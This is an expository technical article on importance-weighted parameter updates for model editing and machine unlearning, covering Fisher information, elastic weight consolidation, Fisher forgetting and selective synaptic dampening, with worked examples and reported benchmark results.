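# Importance-weighted parameter updates for preserving general capabilities in model editing and unlearning

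## What is being protected, and how importance is measured

The weights of a large language model are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and most of them contribute to many abilities. Changing them to correct one fact or delete one body of knowledge can therefore damage arithmetic, instruction-following or knowledge of unrelated facts. Importance-weighted updating methods try to limit that damage. They estimate how much each weight, or each direction in the space of all weights, matters to the abilities that should be preserved, and they restrict changes where the estimate is high.

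### Editing, unlearning and the data behind them

Model editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer on chosen inputs, without retraining from scratch. Suppose a country elects a new president after a model's training data ends. An editing method takes a question about who the president is, along with the new name, and computes a small change to the weights. The edited model should also give the new name when a user rephrases the question, and its answers about other countries should not change.

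Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) point out that European data protection law gives people a right to request deletion of their records, but a model trained on those records retains their information even after they are deleted from the database. Developers may also use unlearning for safety, for example to remove detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In that case, there is no clear list of records to delete.

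The reference solution for unlearning is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, but this can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Mercuri and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, which produces a model whose outputs follow the same distribution as a retrained model's, from approximate unlearning, which allows the distributions to differ. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical bound on that difference. Importance-weighted methods for language models generally have no such bound on how much of the removed knowledge remains, so the evidence that they work comes from tests.

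Model editing and unlearning both need two collections of data. In unlearning, the forget set holds examples of what the model should forget, and the retain set holds examples that represent what it should keep. In editing, the corresponding collections are the new question-answer pairs and the preservation data. The sample representing what the model should keep can be very small. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) represented a model's general knowledge with 256 samples of web text while teaching the model mathematics and programming. An importance score computed on such a sample reflects only the behaviour that the sample exercises.

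The goal is to minimise the loss on the task (the edit or the removal) while keeping drift on the retain set below a tolerance ε. One method is to mix retain examples into every training step, but *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this takes a lot of computation because the preservation data usually far outnumber the edits. An importance estimate condenses the retain set into a fixed set of numbers, which a developer can compute once and reuse for many updates.

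### Unlearning objectives and tests

An unlearning objective is the loss that training minimises in order to remove knowledge. Write p(x) for the probability that the current model gives to a text x, p₀(x) for the original model's probability, and ℓ(x) = −log p(x) for the ordinary training loss. Five objectives recur in this literature:

- Gradient ascent minimises −ℓ(x) on the forget set, which is ordinary training run backwards.
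- Gradient difference minimises −ℓ on the forget set plus α times ℓ on the retain set, where α sets the weight of retention.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) minimises −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p(x)/p₀(x))) on the forget set, where σ is the logistic function and β sets how sharply the objective levels off.
- SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and minimises −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|x|) log p(x) − γ), where |x| is the length of the text and γ is a margin.
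- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a chosen hidden layer: it drives the activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector and holds those on retain text near their original values.

The gradient ascent objective has no lower bound, so it keeps changing the weights long after the model has forgotten the text. NPO fixes this. The derivative of its loss with respect to log p(x) is 2σ(β log(p/p₀)), which equals 1 at the start, as in gradient ascent, and approaches zero as p falls far below p₀. This does not protect other abilities directly, because a bounded objective stops changing the weights sooner but still makes the largest changes to whichever weights have the largest gradients.

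Researchers repeatedly use four tests. TOFU consists of question-answer pairs about invented authors. Because the facts are fictitious, researchers can train a reference model that has never seen the forget set and compare the unlearned model with it. MUSE uses real text, such as books, and measures verbatim recall and knowledge of the content. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which the model should score low after unlearning. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, checks general knowledge, and the model's score on it should not change.

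On TOFU, more thorough removal can come with worse retention. Xiao and colleagues used SimNPO to remove a tenth of the authors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning all the weights without restriction cut the probability of the forgotten answers from 99.2% to 14.4%, not far from the reference model's 10.6%. But it also lowered model utility, TOFU's score for what the model should retain, from 62.7 to 38.9. Training only a LoRA adapter (a small low-rank matrix pair added to each full weight matrix) kept utility at 64.6 but removed the authors much less convincingly. On a statistical comparison with the reference model, where zero is the best possible value, the adapter scored −13.5 and full fine-tuning −1.4.

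Editing does similar harm, but some tests miss it. Ikram and colleagues inserted 3,000 facts into LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by plain fine-tuning. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.5 to 50.0, and its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 69.3 to 45.0. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 69.5 to 69.3.

### Damage as a quadratic function of the update

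Importance scores rest on a local approximation of the retain loss. Let θ₀ be the original weights, d the update and L the retain loss. A Taylor expansion around θ₀ gives

L(θ₀ + d) − L(θ₀) = gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd + terms of third order and higher.

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the retain loss at θ₀. If the linear term vanishes and the update is small, the damage is about ½ dᵀHd. Large entries in H correspond to weights, and pairs of weights, whose movement does more damage.

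The idea is older than language models. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage, which used second derivatives to decide which weights they could remove from a handwriting-recognition network with the smallest increase in error. They dropped the linear term from the Taylor expansion of the error, reasoning that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Before then, researchers usually chose which weights to remove by their size.

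That justification is weak for a large language model. Ikram and colleagues note that developers usually stop training before convergence, and that the preservation data are a proxy for the data that trained the model. Omitting the linear term can matter most for the smallest updates, because the linear term shrinks in proportion to the step and the quadratic term in proportion to its square. With a leftover gradient of 0.01, a curvature of 1 and a step of 0.01 in the direction that increases the loss, the linear term contributes 0.0001 and the quadratic term half as much.

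Measuring damage by how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, removes the problem that arises with retain loss. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the original weights are a minimum and the gradient there is exactly zero, however incomplete the training was. Xiao and colleagues use this measure throughout. Ikram and colleagues get the same result with Bregman divergences, a broader class of distance measures that subtract the linear part by construction. The drawback is that KL treats every departure from the original model as damage, including changes that would have improved its answers on the retain set.

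### Hessian, Gauss-Newton matrix and Fisher information

Three matrices can play the part of H in the quadratic formula, and papers often move between them without comment.

The Hessian is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a neural network it can have negative curvature, in which case a quadratic approximation of the retain loss would fall without limit as the step in some direction grows, which makes no sense as a measure of damage.

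The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only part of the Hessian. Let z be the network's outputs before they become probabilities (the logits), J the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the weights, and H_z the second derivatives of the loss with respect to z. Then

G = average over the data of JᵀH_zJ.

The discarded part is the curvature of the network function, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature.

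The Fisher information is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to its weights:

F = average over inputs x, and over outputs y drawn from the model itself, of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that a small update d causes a KL divergence of ½ dᵀFd plus higher-order terms, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is therefore the appropriate matrix to use when damage is measured by KL divergence.

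For language models, F and G are the same matrix. This is true whenever the loss is the negative log-probability of a softmax over logits. The second derivatives of that loss with respect to the logits do not depend on which output was correct, so averaging them over the model's own outputs does not change them.

Agreement with the Hessian H requires further conditions. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between H and G by the size of the model's remaining prediction errors, so the two coincide when the model fits the data perfectly. No language model does, because a sentence can have many reasonable continuations. But if damage is measured as KL divergence from the original model, the derivative with respect to every logit is zero at θ₀, so the part of the Hessian that G omits vanishes and H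 = G = F. Kunstner and colleagues also warn against a common substitute, the "empirical Fisher", which replaces the model's own outputs with the recorded labels and need not capture curvature at all.

A model with a single weight illustrates the definitions and one limitation, that the weight behind a confident answer gets a low importance score. Let the weight θ be the logit of "yes", so that the probability of "yes" is p = σ(θ). The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p when the output is "yes" and −p when it is "no". The Fisher information is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller, because a small change in the weight barely alters a probability that is already close to 1.

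The quadratic approximation is less accurate for large changes. Moving this confident model to p = 0.5 produces a KL divergence of 0.64, but the formula estimates 0.10. Xiao and colleagues unlearned a 3-billion-weight model on TOFU and also found that the quadratic estimate was on a smaller scale than the drift measured after full training. Both rose with the learning rate and fell as the restriction on the update tightened, so the approximation seems more dependable for comparing updates than for predicting how much harm one will do.

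### From the full matrix to one number per weight

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Even the Hessian for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would take about 560 terabytes. Finding its low-curvature directions takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights.

The usual escape is to keep only the diagonal, which takes as many numbers as the model has weights. The diagonal Fisher gives weight i the score

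Fᵢ = average over x, and over y drawn from the model, of (∂log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)².

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes these scores as measuring how much a small change to each weight would change the network's output. If only weight i changes, by dᵢ, the full second-order damage is ½Fᵢdᵢ². When several weights change together, as millions do in unlearning, the scores give only an approximation of that damage.

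An example with two weights shows how importance scores can reduce damage. Suppose the retain importances are 100 and 1, with no interaction between the weights, and the forget objective affects both equally, so that first-order forgetting is d₁ + d₂, the sum of the two steps. A step of 1 on each weight gives forgetting of 2 and retain damage of ½(100 + 1) = 50.5. Dividing each step by its weight's importance gives steps in the ratio 0.01 to 1. Scaling these until forgetting is again 2 gives steps of 0.0198 and 1.98. The retain damage is then 1.98, about 25 times less for the same first-order forgetting.

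No other update achieves that forgetting with a smaller quadratic penalty. For a general curvature matrix H and a forget push u, the update with the smallest penalty is proportional to H⁻¹u. When H is the Fisher information, Martens analyses this direction as the natural gradient, the steepest route to a goal when distance is measured by change in the model's outputs rather than in its weights.

Dividing by importance reduces the damage to general capabilities only if changing the lightly used weight can produce the forgetting. That weight now moves almost twice as far as before, which also strains the assumption that the update is small. If the forget objective had depended only on the heavily used weight, dividing by importance would not have reduced the damage, because forgetting would still have required changing that weight.

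### What the diagonal misses

Now take two weights with the curvature matrix

[[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

The diagonal entries are equal, so both weights look equally important. Moving both weights by 1 in the same direction does ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9 of damage, while moving one up by 1 and the other down by 1 does ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The first movement is 19 times as damaging as the second, but the diagonal score is 1 for both, which is just over half the damage of the first and ten times the damage of the second.

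This happens when two weights feed the same computation. If the output depends mostly on their sum, raising one and lowering the other leaves it nearly unchanged. A diagonal method cannot find such offsetting changes. Suppose the forget objective depends only on the first weight. Dividing by the diagonal moves that weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, causing damage of 0.5. Using the full matrix also moves the second weight by −0.9, which reduces the damage to 0.095 without affecting the forgetting.

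The problem also occurs in real networks. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they had considered, and found that Optimal Brain Damage removed the wrong weights as a result. Their networks were tiny by present standards, and deleting a weight is a more drastic change than adjusting it slightly, so the error may not be as large in a language model. The cause still applies, because a diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights.

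Some approximations are a compromise between the diagonal and the full matrix, keeping some of the interactions between parameters. The main one for language models is K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two small matrices.

### Three ways to use importance

The simplest use of importance is to penalize changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced to stop networks from losing old tasks while learning new ones, adds (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² to the training loss. This is the diagonal form of the quadratic damage, multiplied by a strength λ. In the example with importances 100 and 1, a constant push uᵢ on each weight balances the penalty at dᵢ = uᵢ/(λFᵢ), the same division by importance as before. A strong enough forget objective can still outweigh the penalty. Xiao and colleagues also note that, for penalties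 in general, λ does not translate into a tolerance ε, so a developer learns the actual drift only after training.

Importance scores can also be used to rescale or mask the update itself. Rescaling divides each weight's step by its importance. A mask freezes weights whose scores exceed a threshold and leaves the rest unrestricted. In the same example, freezing the heavily used weight and moving the other by 2 gives damage of 2.00, compared with 1.98 for the exact division. When importances differ this much, a mask does almost as well as rescaling. With the matrix [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], a mask cannot distinguish the two weights because their scores are equal.

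Projecting the update onto safe directions handles that case. The method works with combinations of weights, which in this example are the joint movement, with curvature 1.9, and the opposed movement, with curvature 0.1. It removes the high-curvature part of the update and keeps the rest, so a push on the first weight alone becomes a step of ½ on that weight and −½ on the other. When scaled up to produce the original amount of forgetting, the step does 0.1 damage, which is a fifth of the damage without projection and close to the minimum possible, 0.095.

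The three forms give different results when forgetting and retention depend on the same direction. If the forget objective pushes both weights upward equally, no update can reach a first-order forgetting of 2 with less than 1.9 in damage. A penalty or a rescaling still lets the model forget, with that damage, while the projection removes the whole update, so the model forgets nothing.

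## Elastic weight consolidation: penalising changes to important weights

The importance-weighted penalty comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and no longer has the data from earlier tasks. Ordinary training on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task depends on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to prevent it. Researchers had already used quadratic penalties as a substitute for old data, but only in small models. EWC needs only first derivatives, and the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of weights, so it can run on much larger networks.

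### The Bayesian argument for the penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and now has to learn task B from data D_B. If the two data sets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. All the information about task A is in the second term, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after training on A. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, the weights at the end of task A, and use the diagonal Fisher score F_i as the precision (the inverse of the variance) of weight i. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so finding the most probable weights means minimising

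L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Each weight behaves as if a spring of stiffness λF_i held it at its old value. Developers choose λ by trial and error. They also have to store the old weights and their importance scores alongside the current weights, which means three numbers per weight instead of one.

### What the 2016 experiments found

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random order, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. With plain training, the network soon lost its ability to do the first task. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved more of that ability but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The comparison with the equal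 penalty is important because it separates the benefit of the importance scores from the benefit of staying near the old weights.

The second test trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, for reaching human level. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several of the games. They still scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

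To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the scores carried some information about importance. But noise confined to changes that should not have affected the output, based on the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that the method's estimates of which weights were unimportant were over-confident. This matters for unlearning because the penalty barely restricts changes to those weights.

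### Turning the method round to forget

In unlearning, the retain set takes the place of the old task, and the new objective is to forget. The simplest version computes F_i on the retain set and adds the penalty to an unlearning objective, such as gradient ascent on the forget set.

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, derived a version for image generators by rearranging Bayes' rule. With D_f for the forget data and D_r for the retain data,

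log p(θ | D_r) = −log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_f, D_r) + constant.

The left side describes the weights that would be plausible if training had used only the retain data. The right side starts from the result of training on all the data and subtracts the contribution of the forget data. Heng and Soh replace the second term on the right with EWC's Gaussian, and they estimate its Fisher scores from images that the original model generates, including images of the concept to be forgotten. If the Gaussian were exact, the contribution of the forget data would cancel out. But it is only an approximation near the original weights, so when the weights move further, the penalty still restricts some of the changes that forgetting requires. Computing Fisher scores only on the retain set avoids this problem.

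Heng and Soh found in early experiments that the penalty alone did not preserve the retained concepts. They therefore added generative replay, which trains the model on images of the retained classes that it produced before unlearning. They also changed the forgetting objective, training the model to produce something else, such as random noise, when a user requests the forgotten concept. They did this because a developer can compute only a lower bound on the log-probability of an image for the generators they studied, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the probability.

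Heng and Soh removed aeroplanes from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They measured the quality of the other nine classes with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. The original model had an FID of 9.67. With replay and a penalty weight of λ = 10, the FID was 9.08. It rose to 126 without replay, and to 19.3 with replay but λ reduced to 1. The penalty therefore helped, but replay made a far bigger difference.

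A separate classifier recognised an aeroplane in the forgotten class with an average probability of 0.98 before unlearning and 0.16 afterwards, where chance would be 0.10. With λ = 1 the probability after unlearning was 0.70, so the weaker penalty left more of the concept in place. If the penalty only traded forgetting against retention, weakening it should have increased forgetting, so this result suggests that a weak penalty can also disrupt training in other ways.

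Heng and Soh then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and trained it to generate images of a middle-aged man when prompted for Brad Pitt. A celebrity detector's average score for Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Images of other celebrities with similar features also changed slightly. The method was less successful at removing nudity, which many prompts can evoke indirectly, for example by naming an artist.

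### Exact, sampled and empirical Fisher scores

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not specify how they computed the Fisher information, and later researchers have computed it in different ways. Because the definition averages over the model's own outputs, computing it exactly for a classifier requires a separate gradient for every class of every example. Drawing one class per example at random from the model's own probabilities takes less computation and gives the right answer on average. The empirical Fisher uses the recorded label instead of a randomly drawn class.

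The method that takes the least compute squares the summed gradients of a whole batch, because common software does not readily provide gradients for single examples. This can make an important weight look unimportant. If one example has a gradient of +1 for a weight and another has −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the sum is 0. Van de Ven notes that two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use this method, which probably makes it the most common version in published results.

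Van de Ven compared the versions on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The table shows each version's final accuracy with its best λ, averaged over 30 runs.

| Fisher calculation | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One label sampled from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
| Recorded label (empirical) | 83.3 | 817 |
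| Recorded labels, squared by batch of 128 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

Every version of the penalty improved the result by about 14 points or more, and the versions differed by less than 2 points. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the order of the last three versions is uncertain. On an easier test with handwritten digits, all the versions reached about 99%.

The versions differed much more in the λ they required, with the batch shortcut needing a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. This is partly because, if the gradients in a batch of 128 are independent and average to zero, the square of their mean is typically 128 times smaller than the mean of their squares. A developer who copies λ from another paper may therefore apply a penalty that is far too weak or far too strong.

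Van de Ven recommends computing exact scores on fewer examples when time is short. This works for two classes, but a language model has 100,000 or more possible tokens at every position, and computing a separate gradient for each is impractical. Sampling the next token from the model is the closest practical substitute, but the language-model experiments described below used the empirical Fisher instead.

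### Why confident answers get little protection

Fisher scores are small where the model is confident, and the empirical version makes this much worse. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace the effect through the last layer of a classifier. Let p_k be the predicted probability of class k, z_k its logit, and y_k a label that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, so the importance of a weight w_k that feeds this logit is

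average of (p_k − y_k)² (∂z_k/∂w_k)².

When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, the first factor is close to zero for every class, so the weights that produce the most reliable answers look unimportant. The scores of weights in earlier layers shrink as well, because their gradients pass through the last layer.

For an output with two classes, where the model gives the correct one probability p, the empirical Fisher score for the correct class's logit is (1 − p)² and the exact score is p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the empirical score falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, a factor of 1,600, while the exact score falls from 0.24 to 0.0099, a factor of 24. The exact score falls less because it includes the wrong class, which contributes 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0098 at p = 0.99, nearly all of the total. The empirical score omits this contribution whenever the recorded label is the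 class the model gives the higher probability.

The fall in the exact score is correct for tiny changes and is a problem only when the weights move far enough to change the answer, as they can in unlearning. In a language model, the scores are averages over many tokens. If the other factors are equal, one token predicted at 0.6 adds as much to an empirical score as 1,600 tokens predicted at 0.99, so text that the model predicts less confidently largely determines which weights the penalty protects.

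To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of all the logits when computing importance. In the two-class example, the reversed probability of the correct class is 1 − p and its score becomes p², which rises from 0.36 to 0.98 as confidence grows. These scores are no longer Fisher information, so the argument connecting the penalty to KL divergence does not apply to them. The reversal also does not always single out the correct class, because the reversed probabilities still add up to 1 and a wrong class with a very negative logit can get a high score too.

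Liu and Chang trained an image classifier on 50 ImageNet classes and then on ten further groups of five classes, without keeping any old images. Final accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with reversed logits. They also trained a model of images and text on four tasks in a row. On one of these, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, the model lost 91% of what it had gained from training with ordinary EWC and 27% with reversed logits.

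Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven criticises for the batch shortcut, and their own code also squares batch gradients. Reversing the logits also changed the scale of the scores. For images of one class, the summed importance of the correct output's weights was 0.22 with ordinary EWC and 41 with reversed logits. With a 190-fold difference, the comparison depends heavily on how well λ suits each method. Liu and Chang present the method as a competitive baseline and do not claim that it is the best available.

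### The penalty in language models

In *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) found that the effect of EWC can fade when developers fine-tune large pretrained language models on different datasets. They rescaled its components in two ways and obtained comparable results with much smaller values of λ on fact-checking and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that the scale of the penalty partly caused the problem, as in van de Ven's image experiments.

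The values of λ can be very large. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all of the roughly 2 billion weights of the open model Gemma2 2B on Lithuanian web text. They computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU and tried six values of λ from 0 to 10¹². Without the penalty, accuracy dropped markedly across their tests, and the model lost mathematical ability, which they attribute to the lack of mathematics in the web text. The model kept its GSM8K performance when λ was above 10⁶, but above about 10¹¹ it barely changed and learned little Lithuanian.

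Between those extremes, EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on the Lithuanian versions of five. This shows that the penalty can work when applied to every weight of a language model at once, but the evidence is limited. Šliogeris and colleagues computed the importance scores on MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so the scores also covered some of the skill that GSM8K measures. The study did not compare EWC with other continual-learning methods. Learning Lithuanian is also an easier case than unlearning, because its training objective is not designed to remove knowledge from the model.

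In model editing, EWC has mostly served as a baseline, with poor results. *WISE* (2024) tested it by editing LLaMA-2-7B on factual questions from the ZsRE dataset. After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning with EWC gave the new answer to 76% of the edited questions, compared with 19% for fine-tuning a single layer with a KL penalty. But with EWC, only 8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, and after a single edit only 2% did.

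The data used to compute the scores may explain this. *LEMoE* (2024), which uses the same kind of baseline, describes its Fisher matrix as computed from past parameter updates. Such scores protect earlier edits but not the model's original knowledge, so they protect nothing at the first edit. If the *WISE* baseline worked the same way, we would expect it to retain its edits and damage almost everything else.

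In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) also found poor retention when they tested EWC on the same question set with T5, a smaller language model. EWC scored 0.67 on the edited questions and 0.50 on retained ones. Their own method, which freezes the original weights and stores each edit in a separate LoRA adapter, scored 0.73 and 0.99.

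Scores computed on general knowledge give better results. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, followed the Gemma2 experiment in taking the empirical Fisher from MMLU, with 1,000 examples. They change one weight matrix in each edited layer. Let K hold the layer's inputs for the new facts, E the changes required in its outputs, and K_p the inputs for earlier edits. The update Δ minimises

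‖ΔK − E‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij².

The first term inserts the new facts, the second preserves earlier edits, and the third is the EWC penalty. Every term is quadratic, so each row of Δ has an exact formula and doesn't require gradient descent.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured specificity, which is how well facts close to the edited ones are preserved. Specificity was 75.7 when Fisher scores weighted the penalty and 72.2 when the penalty was equal for all weights, and 99.9% of the edits succeeded in both cases. Another run with the same number of MMLU examples gave 75.1, so the advantage of Fisher scores appears larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the scores of the highest-scoring 1% of weights with the layer's median lowered specificity to 74.0, so about half of the advantage came from those weights. Importance scores help in this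 setting, but an equal penalty provides most of the protection.

### Importance without retain data

Sometimes a developer has no retain data, for instance because privacy rules required its deletion. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) addresses this case for models that recognise emotions in recorded speech. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues estimate the Fisher information on the forget set and convert it into what they call an inverse square-root weighting.

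The direction of this weighting is unclear. Taken literally, it turns forget-set scores of 100 and 1 into penalties of 0.1 and 1, so the weights that matter most to the forgotten recordings are constrained least. But Ren and colleagues also write that weights with larger estimated importance receive stronger constraints, which would be the opposite if they mean importance to the forget set.

Ren and colleagues also train the model on adversarial examples, which are forget recordings with small alterations that push the model towards a different emotion. When the model had to forget 50 recordings by gradient ascent, adding EWC raised its score on the remaining training data from 0.65 to 0.86. With 100 recordings, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.59. The score on the forgotten recordings stayed at about chance level with EWC, but a method with access to the remaining training data scored above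 0.99 on that data in both cases. The gain cannot all be credited to the penalty, because the runs without EWC allowed much larger alterations (a limit of 0.7 instead of 0.1), which Ren and colleagues found slightly reduced performance.

Importance scores computed on the forget set can show which weights the unwanted data uses, but not which of those weights other abilities also need. In the earlier example, two weights affect forgetting equally but have retain importances of 100 and 1. Their forget-set scores are the same, so any penalty based only on those scores protects both weights equally, whether the penalty rises or falls with the score.

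The speech experiments are a favourable case because the forgotten and retained recordings both require the model to distinguish seven emotions. A forget set of texts on dangerous viruses, by contrast, requires little arithmetic from a language model. Importance scores computed on those texts could be low for the weights used in arithmetic, and an ordinary EWC penalty would then barely protect them. An inverse weighting would protect those weights more strongly, but it would let any weights used for both arithmetic and the virus texts change more freely.

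## Selective synaptic dampening: shrinking the weights that matter most to the forgotten data

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) scores each weight's importance to the forget set and to all the training data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. It involves no further training. Its main predecessor, Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to the weights instead of shrinking them.

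### Fisher forgetting

A model can give wrong answers about deleted images while its weights still contain information about them. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) therefore aim to make the model indistinguishable from one retrained without the images, even to an attacker who inspects the weights. If the loss is quadratic and training has converged, the Newton step −H⁻¹g moves the weights exactly to their retrained values, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the remaining images. In a neural network, the step only approximates retraining, but adding noise to the weights can hide the remaining difference.

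The amount of noise comes from a trade-off. Suppose the difference between weight i and its retrained value has variance σ², and the noise has standard deviation sᵢ. The noise adds about ½Fᵢsᵢ² to the retain loss, where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher score on the retain set, and it limits the information an attacker can extract to σ²/(2sᵢ²). Minimising the first quantity plus λ times the second gives

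sᵢ = (λσ²/Fᵢ)^¼.

Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal Fisher too crude for the Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept the noise. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) describes a version for simpler models that keeps the step and splits it into smaller corrections, which gives a better model but takes longer.

The fourth root makes the protection weak. A weight that is 100 times as important as another gets noise only 3.2 times smaller, so it still contributes 10 times as much expected damage. Every weight receives some noise, and the damage adds up across the network. The formula also leaves out importance to the forget set, so a weight that matters to neither set gets as much noise as one that matters only to the forget set.

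The damage was moderate in the original experiments, where Golatkar and colleagues used a small image classifier pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Removing one class raised the error on retained training images from 0 to 2.6%. When they removed 100 images from a class, the error on those images was 23.3%, close to the retrained model's 19.3%, but the error on retained images reached 8.0%. The classifier took longer to relearn the forgotten data after this method than after gradient ascent, which suggests that this method removed more information. The formal upper bound on the remaining information was too loose to confirm this. For the removed class, the bound was 458,000 nats, or about 130 bits for each of the class's 5,000 images, although 4 bits are enough to record a label.

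Fisher forgetting did far worse in a later benchmark. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. After it removed the rocket class, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes was 1.2%, compared with 72.8% for a retrained model. On a version of the data with 20 broader classes, accuracy was 5.8%. Both figures are close to chance. Foster and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark had also found a severe loss of accuracy. The noise strength λ may explain part of the gap between these results and the original ones, because a value that suits a small pretrained network can be much too high for another model.

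Fisher forgetting was also slower than retraining. Removing the rocket class took 8 hours, while retraining took 30 minutes. Fisher forgetting took 3,225, 5,871 and 28,744 seconds on data with 10, 20 and 100 classes, or roughly 300 seconds per class. Running time would scale this way if the program computed a separate gradient for every possible label of every image, as the exact Fisher information requires.

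### How dampening works

SSD changes only selected weights and has four steps:

1. Compute the diagonal Fisher on all the training data, F_D, and store it.
2. Compute the diagonal Fisher on the forget set, F_forget.
3. Select every weight for which F_forget is more than α times F_D.
4. Multiply each selected weight by min(λF_D/F_forget, 1) and leave the others unchanged.

Suppose α = 10 and λ = 1. A weight with F_D = 0.02 and F_forget = 0.5 has a ratio F_forget/F_D of 25, which is above the threshold of 10, so it shrinks to 0.02/0.5 = 4% of its value. A weight with a ratio of 9 would not change.

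Foster and colleagues started from a cruder rule, which sets every weight with a non-zero forget score to zero. That would ruin the model, since most weights have some importance to both sets. Comparing the two scores protects the weights that matter more widely. Proportional shrinking, instead of setting weights to zero, is meant to change a weight just above the threshold less than one far above it.

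With the settings used in the paper, however, the dampening is always substantial. A selected weight has a ratio above α, so it keeps less than λ/α of its value. For ResNet18 on the CIFAR data, with α = 10 and λ = 1, this is less than 10%. For a face-recognition task, with α = 50 and λ = 0.1, it is less than 0.2%, which practically deletes the weight.

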